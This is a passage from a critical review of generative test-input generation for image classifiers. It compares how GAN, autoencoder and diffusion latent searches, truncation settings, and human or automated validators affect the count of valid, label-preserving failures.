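Zhang and colleagues describe this as an increase of 2% to 10%, confirmed by people "100% of the time". That range covers only the four pairings that improved. The other four did not change, three of them because they were already at 100%, and the average gain over all eight is 2.25 percentage points. Even the largest gain, from 75% to 85%, could be due to chance if both groups had 100 images (p is about 0.08).

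Every image in the second round had passed its validator, yet the volunteers rejected 17% of the blackout digits and 15% of the road scenes with altered light. Zhang and colleagues also report equal or better results in 25 of the 32 comparisons (78%) scored by the four validators, but in eight of those 25 the validator was scoring images it had selected itself.

### Why the two gains differ so much

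The judge explains most of the difference between 5.6 times and a few percentage points. If a share $s$ of a generator's images is valid to begin with, the valid share can grow at most by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s}$$

In Zhang and colleagues' first round, DAIV accepted 2% of DeepXplore's occlusion digits as valid, while the volunteers accepted 96%. The accepted share could grow at most 50-fold by DAIV's count, but only 1.04-fold by the volunteers'. Pixel tools already produced mostly readable pictures, so a better search could make few more of them readable.

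The two studies also used different measures. Dola and colleagues counted how many of 200 seeds led to an accepted test within 30 steps. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of resulting images that were valid, and they do not report how many seeds yielded an image. The two measures can give very different results. On the largest MNIST network, the search with the added score found 52 disagreements and DAIV accepted all of them, so the valid share was 100% even though the other 148 seeds produced nothing.

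The weight may also matter. Dola and colleagues tuned theirs, while Zhang and colleagues fixed theirs in advance for scores on very different scales. DeepKNN measures the distance between two vectors of length 1, which can't exceed 2, so with a weight of 0.01 it changes the objective by at most 0.02. The networks' confidence scores can change by as much as 1, so the acceptance test probably did more than the added score in the two pairings that used DeepKNN.

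The small gain is more relevant to a tester who wants readable failures. The larger one is relevant if the tester accepts only inputs close to the training data and trusts DAIV to recognise them.

### One search, three generative models

Maryam and colleagues asked which kind of generative model yields the most true failures. They ran the same genetic search with a variational autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model on five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza". The search alters a latent vector $z$ by

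$$z' = z + \delta\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)^d$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $\delta$ the step size. It doubles $\delta$ after a round without progress and resets it once the search improves. Small steps started at a ten-thousandth of the range of values that the model normally uses, and large steps at a thousandth. Each search had up to 250 rounds of 25 images.

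Each model got 100 starting images per task. A starting image counted as a true failure only if the classifier first gave it the expected label, the search then made the classifier fail, two raters each recognised one of the task's classes in the resulting image, and both still saw the expected class. The study used 364 raters in all. The table gives the number of true failures per 100 starting images.

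| Task | Small steps: autoencoder | Small steps: GAN | Small steps: diffusion | Large steps: autoencoder | Large steps: GAN | Large steps: diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 5 | 6 | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN | 7 | 5 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| Teddy bear | 9 | 23 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| Pizza | 21 | 36 | 65 | 15 | 44 | 63 |

With large steps, the GAN leads on both digit datasets, but the diffusion model leads by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 and the two other tasks with photographs of objects. With small steps, the diffusion model leads on every task, though by only one image on MNIST. Maryam and colleagues write that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times more labels than the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their counts, 37 and 5, give a factor of about 7.

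They suggest that small, plain pictures give the diffusion process too little to work with. Their diffusion model, a version of Stable Diffusion, had also been trained on colour images before they adapted it to grey digits. The autoencoder was weak on ImageNet instead, where most of its images failed at the first stage and the classifier recognised only 25 of its 100 pizzas. However, 21 of those 25 (84%) became true failures with small steps, compared with 89% for the diffusion model and 36% for the GAN.

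A plain failure count would have hidden nearly all of this. With large steps, 1,104 of the 1,108 starts that passed the first stage ended in a failure, so the count shows little except how many starts each model got past the classifier. Raters confirmed 363 of those failures, or 33%, as true. With small steps they confirmed 271 of 715, or 38%. (These shares are on the low side, because an image on which the raters disagreed counts as unconfirmed.)

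Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps save time without clearly harming validity or labels, which is roughly true of the totals. On SVHN, though, the diffusion model's true failures fell from 15 to 4 while its overall failure count rose from 66 to 95, so a tester who tuned the step size by overall count would have found fewer true failures.

Weissl and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2026 experiment on larger ImageNet classifiers. They compared Maryam and colleagues' framework with Mimicry, which blends images inside a GAN, and with their own tool, HyNeA, which trains a small control network for each image to steer a diffusion model towards a failure and penalises the amount of change. HyNeA and the framework fooled the three classifiers every time, and Mimicry did so in 82% to 95% of cases. Human raters judged that the original label still fit 79% of HyNeA's images, 46%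 of the framework's and 29% of Mimicry's.

The raters saw 20 images from HyNeA and 20 from Mimicry, which is enough to support the gap between those two. They saw only four from the framework, all of pizzas and teddy bears, so the 46% is weakly supported. The 20 people who gave valid responses also agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.34).

### Keeping samples close to the average

Riccio and Tonella thought that latent searches produce invalid images partly because the vectors stray into regions the model has not learned. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* tested a related idea by changing one setting of the generative model, StyleGAN2. Truncation pulls each latent vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar{w}$:

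$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \leq 1$$

At $\psi = 1$ nothing changes. Lower values give more typical pictures with less variety.

The main method generates an image of a known class and then mixes in features of a rival class. It uses a binary search to find the smallest mixture that changes the classifier's answer. An automated screen discards images that differ too much from the starting image. The run ends when it has 25 failing images. Two assessors then judge, with a single yes or no, whether each image is valid and still belongs to its original class.

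| Setting, MNIST | Seeds used | Confirmed, of 25 | Seeds per confirmed failure | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 504 | 11 (44%) | 46 | 0.194 |
| $\psi = 0.9$ | 518 | 12 (48%) | 43 | 0.224 |
| $\psi = 0.8$ | 461 | 16 (64%) | 29 | 0.215 |
| $\psi = 0.7$ | 549 | 14 (56%) | 39 | 0.190 |
| $\psi = 0.6$ | 455 | 20 (80%) | 23 | 0.152 |
| $\psi = 0.5$ | 448 | 17 (68%) | 26 | 0.143 |
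| Adaptive | 161 | 15 (60%) | 11 | 0.252 |

(The text of the paper gives 42 seeds for the first row. The diversity score is the average perceived difference between pairs of confirmed images.)

The adaptive setting starts without truncation and lowers $\psi$ only for seeds that fail the screen. It used the fewest seeds, which saves computing time because a program screens them. The paper presents this as a saving in human effort, but the assessors looked at 25 images in every setting. They viewed 1.7 images per confirmed failure with the adaptive setting and 1.25 at $\psi = 0.6$.

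The rise from 44% to 80% is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.02), but it is less convincing than it looks because 0.6 was the best of five values tried. With 25 images per setting, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (27% to 63% and 61% to 91%). The general upward trend is more believable than the peak at 0.6, which differs from the result at 0.5 by only three images. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from 52% to 68% at the same setting, while the adaptive version brought no gain. FashionMNIST had little room to improve because its share was already 92% without truncation.

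The two assessors settled disagreements by discussion, so there is no measure of how often they differed. They also knew which class each picture was supposed to show. Someone asked whether a smudge is a valid 5 will probably say yes more often than someone asked to name the digit will call it a 5.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also limits invalid changes, by staying within the latent space and using automated measures of how close each image is to its seed. The truncation results suggest that such limits help, but even at the best setting the assessors rejected a fifth of the MNIST images.

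### Machine time, rater time and repeated faults

Because these experiments follow each search to its end, they show how much work each true failure takes. But they mostly limit the number of search steps or rounds, and the time each one takes can vary enormously. On CIFAR-10, Maryam and colleagues' diffusion model needed 1.9 seconds per image, and the GAN needed 0.0017.

With large steps, the diffusion model took about 26 minutes of computing per true failure and the GAN about 15 seconds, assuming that the program generates the 25 images of a round one after another. But raters had to look at 14 of the GAN's failures to find each true one, compared with 2.4 of the diffusion model's. A team with a fast validator or cheap raters might reasonably prefer the GAN, even though it ranks far behind in the table. Training time can favor the diffusion model. The GAN for ImageNet took 15 days to train,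 while adapting the ready-made diffusion model to the two ImageNet classes took half an hour.

Counting true failures also treats each one as a separate discovery. The diffusion model's 37 on CIFAR-10 could all come from one confusion, such as cats that the classifier takes for dogs, and GAN failures with 5 different causes would then be more useful. The diversity score in the truncation study doesn't settle this, because pictures that look different can fail for the same reason. Dunn and colleagues' planted faults offer a more direct test, in which researchers would put known faults into a classifier and count how many each tool's true failures expose. Maryam and colleagues plan a similar test with artificial faults.
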